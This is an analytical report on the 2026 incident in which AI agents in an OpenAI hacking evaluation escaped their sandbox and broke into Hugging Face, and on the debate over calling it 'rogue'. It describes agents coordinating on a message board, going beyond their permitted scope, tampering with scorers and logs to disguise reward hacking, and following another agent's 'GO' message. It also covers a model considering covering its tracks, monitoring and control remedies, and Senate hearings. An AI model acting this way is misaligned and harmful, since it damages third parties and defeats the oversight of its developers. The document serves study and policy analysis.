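### Behavior that nobody asked for

Purely mechanical wording, like that of the second headline, can hide the behavior that most needs explaining. Davis worries in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that human terms exaggerate the threat from AI, but mechanical terms can understate it.

Moody's article describes an example from May 2026, when OpenAI agents that had taken over an old German-language wiki created an account with what looked like an administrator's name. One letter was a Cyrillic character that looks almost identical to the Latin one. A strictly mechanical report that software created an account with a Cyrillic letter in its name would be true, but it would omit that the name could fool people. Moody objects to the word "rogue" but still writes that the agents "impersonated humans", and it is hard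 to see how else to convey the problem so briefly. Readers can recognize that risk without believing that the software wanted to deceive anyone.

Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience*, tries to describe such cases without mentioning motives. Trent argues that AI systems do exactly what people told or allowed them to do, and compares them to a GPS that finds the fastest way to the airport by driving through a park. But telling a system to do something is very different from merely failing to prevent it, and nobody tells a GPS to drive through a park. Trent grants that the result often violates the user's intent, which makes "obedience" an odd name for it.

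Navaroli's story has the same difficulty. The child at the hotel only used a password that worked, but a parent who had said no to screens that day would still want to know. Salvaggio's essay quotes a line from one of the agents in the July incident, saying that the attack was outside the intended scope and that the agents should continue. Whoever designs the next test needs to know about that line, whether or not there was any thinking behind it.

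Replacing "goal" with "success condition" could affect which failures people can discuss. The new term suits misspecification very well. In the boat-racing game, the success condition was points when it should have been finishing the race, and the term draws attention to the people who chose it. Scheming is much harder to describe this way, because a scheming system pursues something other than the success condition its developers set. Officials who adopted the whole list would find it easy to describe badly chosen targets but awkward to describe hidden ones, which is roughly the reverse of the problem with "rogue". They could get around this if they thought to ask whether the software behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

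## The Hugging Face incident of 2026 and the dispute over what to call it

Much of the 2026 argument about the word "rogue" concerns one event. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts in August, so readers can check each description against what the software did.

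### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to see what the models could do. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed.

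OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but the isolation failed. Agents stuck on their tasks began leaving one another messages on an improvised board, then looked for help on other companies' systems.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes a study of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. It reports that between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

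| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11 | Agents start running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
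| July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring flags unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The known damage was small. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and found no sign of changes to its public models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also entered other companies' environments. It paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

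Early news reports said that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Some did, but METR and Redwood found that the reason agents gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to produce flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

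### Why this looks like reward hacking

OpenAI names reward hacking as a main cause and illustrates the term with the boat-racing game. The agents worked toward a good score mostly without using the skill it was supposed to measure.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the habit to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received full credit. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools couldn't set the time. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned the reward. Each reward made similar behavior more likely later.

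Suppose a task has no legitimate solution, and the score is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for anything else. An honest report that the task cannot be solved always scores 0. An illicit answer that has probability *p* of being accepted scores *p* on average, so cheating has a higher average score than honesty whenever *p* is above zero.

Now suppose the model attempts such tasks 1,000 times. It reports honestly 950 times and cheats 50 times. Ten of the cheats work, earning one point each, so the average score is 0.01 per attempt. A common training method makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Every honest report scores 0, just below the average, while cheating averages 0.2. The model will therefore cheat a little more often in the next round, although nobody wanted it to.

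The obvious fix is to reward a model for honestly reporting that a task can't be solved. The reward would have to be more than 0.2, say 0.3. But if every such report got 0.3, the model would do better to call a hard task impossible than to submit a legitimate answer with a one-in-four chance of being right. The reward therefore has to depend on whether the task is actually impossible, which developers may not know. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that doesn't prove those tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

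A penalty could work too. If monitors caught half of all cheating and training deducted a point each time, cheating would earn an average of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is worse than honesty. But any kind of cheating the monitors always missed would still earn 0.2, so the penalty might teach the model to cheat in ways that are harder to see.

The calculation applies to training, but the break-in happened during an evaluation, when OpenAI was measuring the models' abilities. It can therefore explain a habit the model learned in training, but not behavior driven by a reward during the test. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, suspected early on that training was the key to explaining the incident. OpenAI's records support this, since they show this kind of cheating becoming more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company says only that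 this "may have contributed" to the July incident.

### Whether the models went rogue

ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, collected headlines from the first week. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle said a model "went rogue", and *Time* asked how OpenAI had "lost control" of one. Experts disagreed about these words from the start.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it resorted to cheating. The cheating is well documented, but the August reports, published after he spoke, make it hard to defend his claim that the AI did what it was asked. OpenAI had asked each agent to attack a particular program, and at least one agent noted in its reasoning that this didn't include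 Hugging Face. Others stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and information for the group. Some ended their own attempts early so that the rest could learn how the scorer would react.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told the same magazine that "rogue" fits if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals of its own. He also thought hacking another company was plainly a forbidden way to complete the task, even if nobody had written that down.

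Hobbhahn's description agrees best with what investigators later found, but it sets a low bar for calling behavior rogue. The racing boat's behavior was clearly unintended too, and few people would call it rogue. If the word covers both cases, it mostly describes how far the behavior strayed and how much it mattered, and officials can no longer use it to work out what kind of failure to look for.

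#### Signs of scheming

The agents tried to make their cheating look legitimate by tampering with the scorer, the records of their own work and the programs they were supposed to attack. This comes close to the literal definition of scheming, because they appeared to be doing the task while pursuing the score by other means.

The agents were much less prone to deceiving people. METR and Redwood searched for attempts to mislead humans and found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to do so. In one of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious software change under a misleading description. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. A system with a secret long-term goal would presumably have tried harder to hide its deceptions, but the agents discussed theirs openly in their written reasoning, and none of the tampering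 OpenAI observed altered the logs its monitors use.

Another case suggests that this isn't entirely reassuring. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes an earlier test at Anthropic in which the model Claude Mythos came across an answer key. A tool that translated some of the model's internal activity into words showed it considering how to cover its tracks. Here too the aim was a better test score, but the model's written reasoning might not have revealed this kind of concealment.

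#### Doing what one was told

Alexander accepts that the OpenAI models were in some sense only doing what they had been told, but argues that this is how misalignment "was always going to work". His example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and obeys by converting the whole world into them.

This answers Woodward and anyone else who thinks an ordinary explanation makes the event less worrying. If a harmless request and a badly designed reward are enough to produce an attack on another company, a developer can't rule out such attacks by showing that its model has no malice. But the incident only partly supports the argument, because paperclip stories assume a system that pursues one goal without limit, and some of these agents set limits. One read about the break-in on the message board, called it "clearly unethical" and refused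 to take part. Others vetoed a plan to email someone outside the company, and at least one took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

Alexander also reports that Samuel Hammond reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The July models wouldn't qualify. OpenAI blocked the test the day after the July 19 alert and reported shutting down the research model and related models by July 23, although it found one more version on July 29.

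#### A careless experiment

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, blames OpenAI. In his account, a language model can only produce text, so the hacking required a second program, called a harness, that prompts the model for a plan and then carries it out. Language models often produce odd plans, so a careful company restricts what the harness can do. He sees the real story as OpenAI's "sloppiness" rather than a surprising new ability or a rogue agent. He criticizes early coverage that suggested otherwise, including an Associated Press report that mentioned *The Terminator*.

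The evidence for sloppiness is strong, and became stronger after Newport wrote. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI hadn't applied its usual monitoring to the test. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

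Newport's description of the software has proved less accurate. He describes one harness carrying out one strange plan, but the attack involved 1,200 agents that divided up the work, shared discoveries and took instructions from each other. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. One of the independent investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes it as a major warning shot. Newport's argument requires only that the company was careless, which can be true even if the technology has also become more dangerous.

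### Civilizations or running water

The dispute resumed at the end of August, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident as a historical epic in *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (2026). In his version, three successive "civilizations" of agents rise and fall, and two of the leading agents are named after Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that Patel had confused a program with a person. He said in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Seth also worried that such language could distract people from OpenAI's lax isolation and testing, and persuade some that AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini also saw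 a distraction. He wrote that the models hadn't wanted to escape and that the focus should be on the race between laboratories, which gives them a reason to neglect security.

Patel replied in an addendum that all abstractions are imperfect, and that he saw no value in avoiding words for intention and collaboration "when a behavior is impossible to make sense of without these concepts". The agents had called themselves a "collective" and a "swarm", and had written about sacrifice. Their vocabulary is weak evidence that such words apply, because models learn to write from human text and will describe themselves in human terms whether or not those terms are accurate.

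The agents' actions are better evidence, and one episode is a useful test of both descriptions. An agent was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its instructions didn't allow real harm. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and went ahead.

Seth's comparison to water on a slope doesn't account for agents that stop because of an instruction or start again because of a message from other agents. Anyone who relied on it would think of stronger containment, but might not think of teaching agents to distrust orders from strangers, which OpenAI now says it is doing. Patel's comparison to an epic about Alexander makes the episode easy to follow. But it also invites readers to imagine loyalty and courage, which the episode doesn't require, and makes it easy to overlook the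 staff who noticed the message board in May.

Neither side needs to settle whether the agents have experiences. Sean Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends human-like language because it helps people predict agents' behavior better than the alternatives do. Alex Mallen of Redwood, who helped with the research for Patel's essay, told Axios that the incident is extremely hard to discuss without such language. He compared earlier models to pupils who cheat by looking at an answer sheet, and said these were more like a whole class that secretly tries to break into the teacher's office. His comparison also describes the agents in human terms, but it makes people think of exams and supervision instead of war.

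Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, would have preferred the incident to be described in the style of an official plane crash report, and sees it as more a systems problem than an alignment problem. But a dry account can also leave things out. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report treated the problem as mostly prosaic and quoted almost none of the models' or staff's reasoning.

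Of the critics Axios quoted, only the investor Chamath Palihapitiya made a prediction about the law. He expected people to use the essay in a campaign to shut down open-source AI. If that happened, it would be an example of language influencing policy, though not of the imbalance that most critics of "rogue" have in mind.

### The safeguard each description suggests

People who described the incident differently tended to recommend different remedies. The table pairs each description with the safeguard that most naturally follows from it. Some of the people named made the connection themselves, and the other pairings are inferences from how people described the problem.

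| Description | Who used it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a test | Woodward, OpenAI | Better rewards |
| A badly sealed experiment | Newport, Seth | Better isolation |
| Behavior far outside what was intended | Hobbhahn | Monitoring |
| A company cutting corners in a race | Catalini | Company liability |
| A model that has gone rogue | Representative Ted Lieu | A power to shut it down |

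Better rewards deal with the habit itself. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that consider how an agent completed a task and give credit for correctly identifying a broken task or stopping safely. It is hard to decide which methods to penalize. As OpenAI points out, developers often want a model to find a clever shortcut, so a reward that punished every unexpected method would make the model less useful.

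Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever had caused the agents' behavior. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly of Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have found a way to cut the test off completely from the outside world. OpenAI had tested its isolation beforehand, but the agents got past it by using flaws that nobody knew about. This is a reason to build several independent barriers, which OpenAI says it is now doing.

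Monitoring might have caught the attack in time. OpenAI estimates that its current system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for. Alerts also help only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI staff saw some of this behavior in May, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an alert in June didn't stop the testing either.

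Company liability would give developers a reason to pay for the other safeguards. Justin Cappos, a professor quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, argues that competition leaves companies little incentive to adopt controls on their own. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses. That was a request from one company to another, whereas a liability law would let victims demand compensation. Such a law would still leave companies to work out which precautions to take.

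A shutdown power is the remedy most closely tied to the word "rogue". When Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu called it a response to a model that "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*). OpenAI had little trouble deciding to switch its models off once it knew what they were doing, and the longer delay came earlier, when nobody understood what was happening. Even so, the company took ten days from the July 19 alert to find and shut down the last version of the research model. Requiring companies to be able to stop everything quickly would therefore have helped somewhat, but it wouldn't have prevented the break-in, which was over before the alert.

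Running the test with the same instructions and controls that customers get produced the hundredfold improvement, but none of these descriptions brings to mind such a mundane measure. OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards because a test under full restrictions would reveal less about what the models can do. A regulator might still want a company to explain which safeguards it had removed and why. The Next Web notes that European reporting rules may not even cover the model that did most of the work.

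### One event, two failures

The incident began with misspecification. OpenAI wanted models that solve problems legitimately, but some of its training rewarded them for getting the right result by any means. It then became a loss of control in the broad sense used by Chin and colleagues, because OpenAI's ability to notice and intervene had broken down. It doesn't meet the narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since the company regained control at a manageable cost. OpenAI uses both vocabularies, attributing the event to reward hacking and calling it a warning that today's models could cause "loss-of-control incidents".

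This weakens the contrast the critics draw between "rogue AI" and badly specified goals. If these were separate problems, an official who studied one would have less time for the other. But anyone who investigated the "rogue" models thoroughly would have spent much of that time on rewards, impossible tasks and scoring. OpenAI itself first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies for hard tasks, according to its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September.

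But an official could also stop at the first explanation. A law on isolation or emergency shutdown would respond to this incident without changing the rewards. Whether the word "rogue" makes officials more likely to stop there depends on whether people treat it as an explanation of what went wrong or as a reason to look for one.

The overlap is also partial. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents like these on purpose, so stronger defenses against them would help with one kind of misuse, but not with cloned voices on the telephone. The incident did not involve flattery. Isolation, monitoring for break-ins and an off switch would not have corrected the badly chosen measure in the healthcare software.

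## What was said in legislative hearings and committee reports

On September 30, 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026). If the word "rogue" makes legislators think of mutiny and forget other failures, this hearing is an obvious place to look for the effect.

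### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, chaired the Senate subcommittee hearing. Three weeks earlier, he had opened an inquiry into OpenAI with a letter that cited experts' warnings about existential risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the letter. He also called the company's handling of its test "reckless". LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that at the hearing Hawley was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but deeply concerned about cyberattacks by agents.

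Hawley argued that if a recklessly made agent crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, its makers should be responsible. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also mocked executives who admit that their product is "out of control" and then deny responsibility for it. Higgins and Brookings worry that human-like language shifts blame from the company to the machine, but Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI" and used it to argue that the company is to blame. The headline of Krishnan (2026), *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, sums up much of the discussion.

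Five witnesses testified. Chris Painter is president of METR, one of the two organizations that investigated the incident, and Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. Paul Ohm is a law professor at Georgetown University, and Kurt Gaudette works for Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company.

The table groups the main concerns and proposals in press accounts of the hearing and in Kokotajlo's published testimony by the failure the speaker described, whatever words they used. Those that could apply to several failures are in the "general" row. Competition with China has its own row because it is an argument about how strictly to regulate, not a way for an AI system to fail.

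| Subject | Concerns | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming and loss of control | Models that hide their goals (Hobbhahn); AI systems that build their successors with little supervision (Kokotajlo) | Independent evaluators inside companies, closer monitoring and readable reasoning (Hobbhahn); less computing power for automating AI research (Kokotajlo) |
| Misspecification and reward hacking | Agents that cheated on tests and tried to conceal it (Painter) | None reported |
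| Sycophancy | None reported | None reported |
| Misuse | An attack on a water utility (Gaudette); fraud (Senator Moody) | Better sharing of information about attacks, and a clear federal contact for operators (Gaudette) |
| General | Harm to children (Senator Moody); incidents that companies never disclose (Senator Kim) | Liability (Hawley, Ohm); disclosure of incident logs (Kokotajlo); mandatory safety standards (Democratic senators) |
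| Competition with China | Falling behind (Senators Scott, Ernst and Peters) | Continued development with stronger safeguards (Ernst) |

Reporters pick the most quotable remarks, so these accounts can't show how much time each subject received. But the proposals partly support the critics, because the most detailed technical ones deal with systems that hide what they are doing.

Hobbhahn's *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) concentrates on scheming. He told the senators that researchers already see it. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people couldn't clearly interpret, he answered, "Minus 12 months." His concern went well beyond the July incident, in which METR and Redwood had found that the agents rarely tried to mislead people.

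In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a chance of about 50% that companies will automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each use roughly half their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested cutting that to something like 10%. He spoke of "rogue swarms" and compared the limits on METR's inquiry to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. He used this comparison to ask for more disclosure, and none of the proposals in these accounts was a kill switch.

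The senators heard about reward hacking. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Painter's account that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, and that those that joined the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and spent days trying to conceal their cheating. Painter called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. Yet nobody seems to have proposed a rule about what companies may reward in training, although OpenAI had named reward hacking as a main cause. Hobbhahn came closest when he asked Congress to encourage companies to make AI training as predictable as other kinds of engineering. The monitoring he proposed could also catch cheating, whatever its cause.

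The hearing covered misuse in more detail than its title would suggest. Gaudette told the senators about an attacker who had used an AI system to try to break into a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system guided the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry", not necessarily inventing new kinds of attack. Gaudette added that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks. Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, brought up fraud and harm to children.

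China may have drawn more of the subcommittee's attention than rogue AI did. Joni Ernst argued that China wouldn't pause AI development if the United States did, and Rick Scott repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that slowing down would put the country at a disadvantage. Gallego doubted that a government that severely restricts the internet would let "AI rogue agents" run wild in its own economy. In that exchange, the idea of an uncontrollable machine was used to argue for regulation, while fear of a rival country was used to argue for regulating less. A rule against flattery or badly chosen targets would meet the same objection about China.

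### A break-in that nobody intended

Ohm told the senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". But no employee did those things, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains why that matters.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who access a computer without authorization. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally and knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, also points out that the law depends on a human having intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act.

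Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle this is. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a charge under the law as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, argued that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know this might happen. Each new incident strengthens Kajunju's argument, but knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is better evidence of carelessness than of intent, because a company can know that without knowing that they are breaking into a particular one.

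Ohm's comparison also complicates the advice to avoid human-like language. Brookings wants lawmakers to say that only people and institutions "decide". On that view, whoever chose costs as a measure of illness is responsible for the healthcare software. The people responsible for the break-in were careless but didn't intend a crime, so prosecutors may be unable to convict anyone under a law that requires intent. Saying the agents intended it doesn't help either, because prosecutors can't put software on trial.

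Ohm therefore recommended strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if no one was careless or meant to cause them. A victim would no longer have to show whether an agent was scheming or chasing a badly designed reward. He also wanted to let people sue developers under the hacking law when an agent carries out a cyberattack.

These remedies cover fewer harms than their reasoning would support. Ohm proposed strict liability for physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, and in LaCasse's account he tied the injuries to cyber incidents. Under such a rule, a patient whom the healthcare software overlooked would have no claim, because no computer was attacked, and neither would someone whom a chatbot flattered into a ruinous investment. Here the subject of the hearing seems to have limited what the remedy would cover. But Ohm also pointed to broader,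 older laws, such as state negligence and product-liability law and the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and he called for a comprehensive privacy law.

A court may consider the intent problem before Congress does. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems, but did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

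### The same chairman on chatbots

A year earlier, on September 16, 2025, Hawley had chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on the harm chatbots do. The witnesses included Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, whose teenage sons had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Raine described a chatbot that had become his son's closest companion and was always ready to validate him, which is a severe example of sycophancy. Unlike the 2026 hearing on agents that ignored their limits, this one was largely about products that were too agreeable.

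Flattery doesn't appear in the accounts of the second hearing, but that is weak evidence that talk of "rogue" AI displaced it, because the same senator had already held a separate hearing on flattery. Showing displacement would require counting hearings on each failure over several years to see whether those on chatbots became rarer as those on agents became more common.

A full hearing transcript shows what senators asked about, how long they spent on it and which remedies witnesses offered. The reasons for that emphasis are much harder to learn from a transcript, because the chairman chooses the subject and witnesses before anybody speaks. Hawley had an obvious reason to invite people who study misaligned agents, since a group of agents had just attacked a company. He would probably have invited most of them even if the hearing had been called "AI Agent Security".

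Hawley's preferred remedy, liability, also predates the incident. In May 2023 he asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why Congress shouldn't simply let people harmed by AI sue. Soon after the chatbot hearing he co-sponsored a bill to treat AI systems as products, and in 2026 he proposed liability again, this time for agents. He proposed much the same remedy for different failures, so it is hard to see what the word "rogue" added to his views, though one senator's consistency doesn't prove that wording never matters.

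At a House hearing on AI security in June 2026, before the break-in, an opening statement expressed concern about coding tools built on foreign models. It also linked agents to "an entirely new attack surface", meaning new openings for intruders, according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press. By September, senators were discussing agents as the intruders. The break-in alone could explain that change, but it reached Congress together with the word "rogue", so comparing the two hearings can't separate the effect of the incident from the effect of the word.

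Members also raise their own worries, whatever a meeting's theme. An article on the website of Rep. Min's office describes a 2026 House roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". One Republican asked whether it should be illegal for AI to put a real person's likeness into pornographic images, and a Democrat raised AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran. Another Republican, John McGuire, feared that a model might reach a moral conclusion and stop American forces from using lethal force. This is also a fear of disobedience, though few people who warn of rogue AI have in mind a model that disobeys for moral reasons.

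### Six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied an earlier series of hearings called "Oversight of AI". A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the six hearings in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Three covered rules and legislation in general, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. In all, 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony.

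Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then looked for ideas that came up repeatedly across the hearings. Leach analyzed statements, usually about three lines long, to find broad themes rather than patterns in individual words, so the study has no count of how often anyone said "rogue" or "control". Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators adopted.

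The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but that current systems couldn't yet. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, later listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach found that senators often dropped the caveats industry witnesses had included.

Speakers also described AI as inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

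The third idea, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies are building technology that promotes American values. Senator Chris Coons wanted AI to strengthen open markets and democracy rather than reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. The head of a company that detects deepfakes warned against copying China's state-driven regulation. Ernst's remark in 2026 that China wouldn't pause would fit both this idea and the second one. Legislatures in countries that don't see themselves as China's main rival might talk about AI differently.

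Leach argues that three hopeful or patriotic ideas, none of them about rogue AI, kept existing harms such as automated scams, discrimination and environmental damage from getting proper attention. If Leach is right, critics of "rogue" have noticed a real neglect of present harms but blamed the wrong kind of talk for it.

The genie metaphor is especially hard for them to explain. A genie that nobody can put back in its bottle suggests lost control and sounds at least as alarming as "rogue". Yet in Leach's account, it supported the view that limiting the technology was neither possible nor desirable. The same image could instead lead a worried senator to demand emergency powers.

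Leach's findings depend heavily on one person's judgment. Leach coded the material alone and doesn't report how many statements fell under each theme, so another reader might have found a fourth theme. The paper is also openly critical of the industry. It draws on theories about how powerful groups shape what people believe to be in their interest, and Leach looked specifically for ideas that rest on visions of progress or favor the industry. That search could easily miss a warning that AI might escape human control. The paper describes industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants, but elsewhere counts 21 witnesses. The abstract describes the industry's presence as overwhelming, though ten of 21 would be slightly less than half.

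Loss of control did come up. At one of the six hearings, held on July 25, 2023 and recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), Blumenthal spoke of warnings about human extinction and said he wanted a new agency to invest in countermeasures against "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios". So Leach's study is better evidence that other ideas were widespread than that rogue AI was unimportant. A second coder could settle how much time the senators gave to each failure by classifying every statement according to the failure it described.

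### Reports by state committees

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI and advise on laws, and analyzed the reports that 18 of them had published. The reports all came out between 2020 and 2025, before the Hugging Face incident.

Migineishvili and colleagues recorded every explicit mention of a risk, however brief, and matched it to one or more of 24 categories in the AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from 65 research documents. They compared the share of state reports that mentioned each risk with the share of research documents that did. The table lists the categories most relevant to this dispute.

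| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 32% | 27% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 22% |
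| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 48% | 0% |

None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. If each report had been as likely as a research document to mention that risk, the chance that all 18 would omit it would have been less than one in 100,000. Half mentioned unequal performance across groups, the failure in the healthcare software. The imbalance in these committees' reports was the reverse of the one that critics of the term "rogue" describe.

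Small differences in the table mean little, because each of the 18 reports accounts for more than five percentage points. The 16% for cyberattacks and weapons corresponds to three reports. The paper's text gives 13%, but no whole number of reports would produce that figure. The comparison also favors the research documents, because the repository consists of work written to classify AI's risks, while some of the state reports are only a few pages long. There is no category for sycophancy, and the nearest one, overreliance, appears in five reports.

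The committees neglected one ordinary kind of failure, a lack of capability or robustness, meaning that systems don't work well enough. Only four reports mentioned it, compared with more than half of the research documents. Fear of rogue AI can't explain its absence from reports that never mention AI pursuing its own goals.

Hope about AI's benefits is a better candidate, as it was in Leach's study. Migineishvili and colleagues rated how thoroughly each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, giving two points for a substantial discussion, one for a brief mention and none for no mention. For government services, the 18 reports scored 30 of a possible 36 points on benefits and 21 on risks. For health, they scored 23 and 17. For agriculture, they described benefits but no risks.

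The committees also tended to present AI as unavoidable, and many heard mostly from industry, government and academics. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from companies and three from civic groups. This mix of participants may help explain the committees' optimism, though a state that hopes to attract AI companies has other reasons to emphasize the benefits.

The committees often recommended public education, risk assessments and human oversight, without defining terms such as "high-risk" or "misuse". Georgia's committee urged legislators to keep updating state law but didn't specify which laws. Vermont's, which reported in 2020, recommended no new state regulation of AI.

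## Bills and rules written for loss of control

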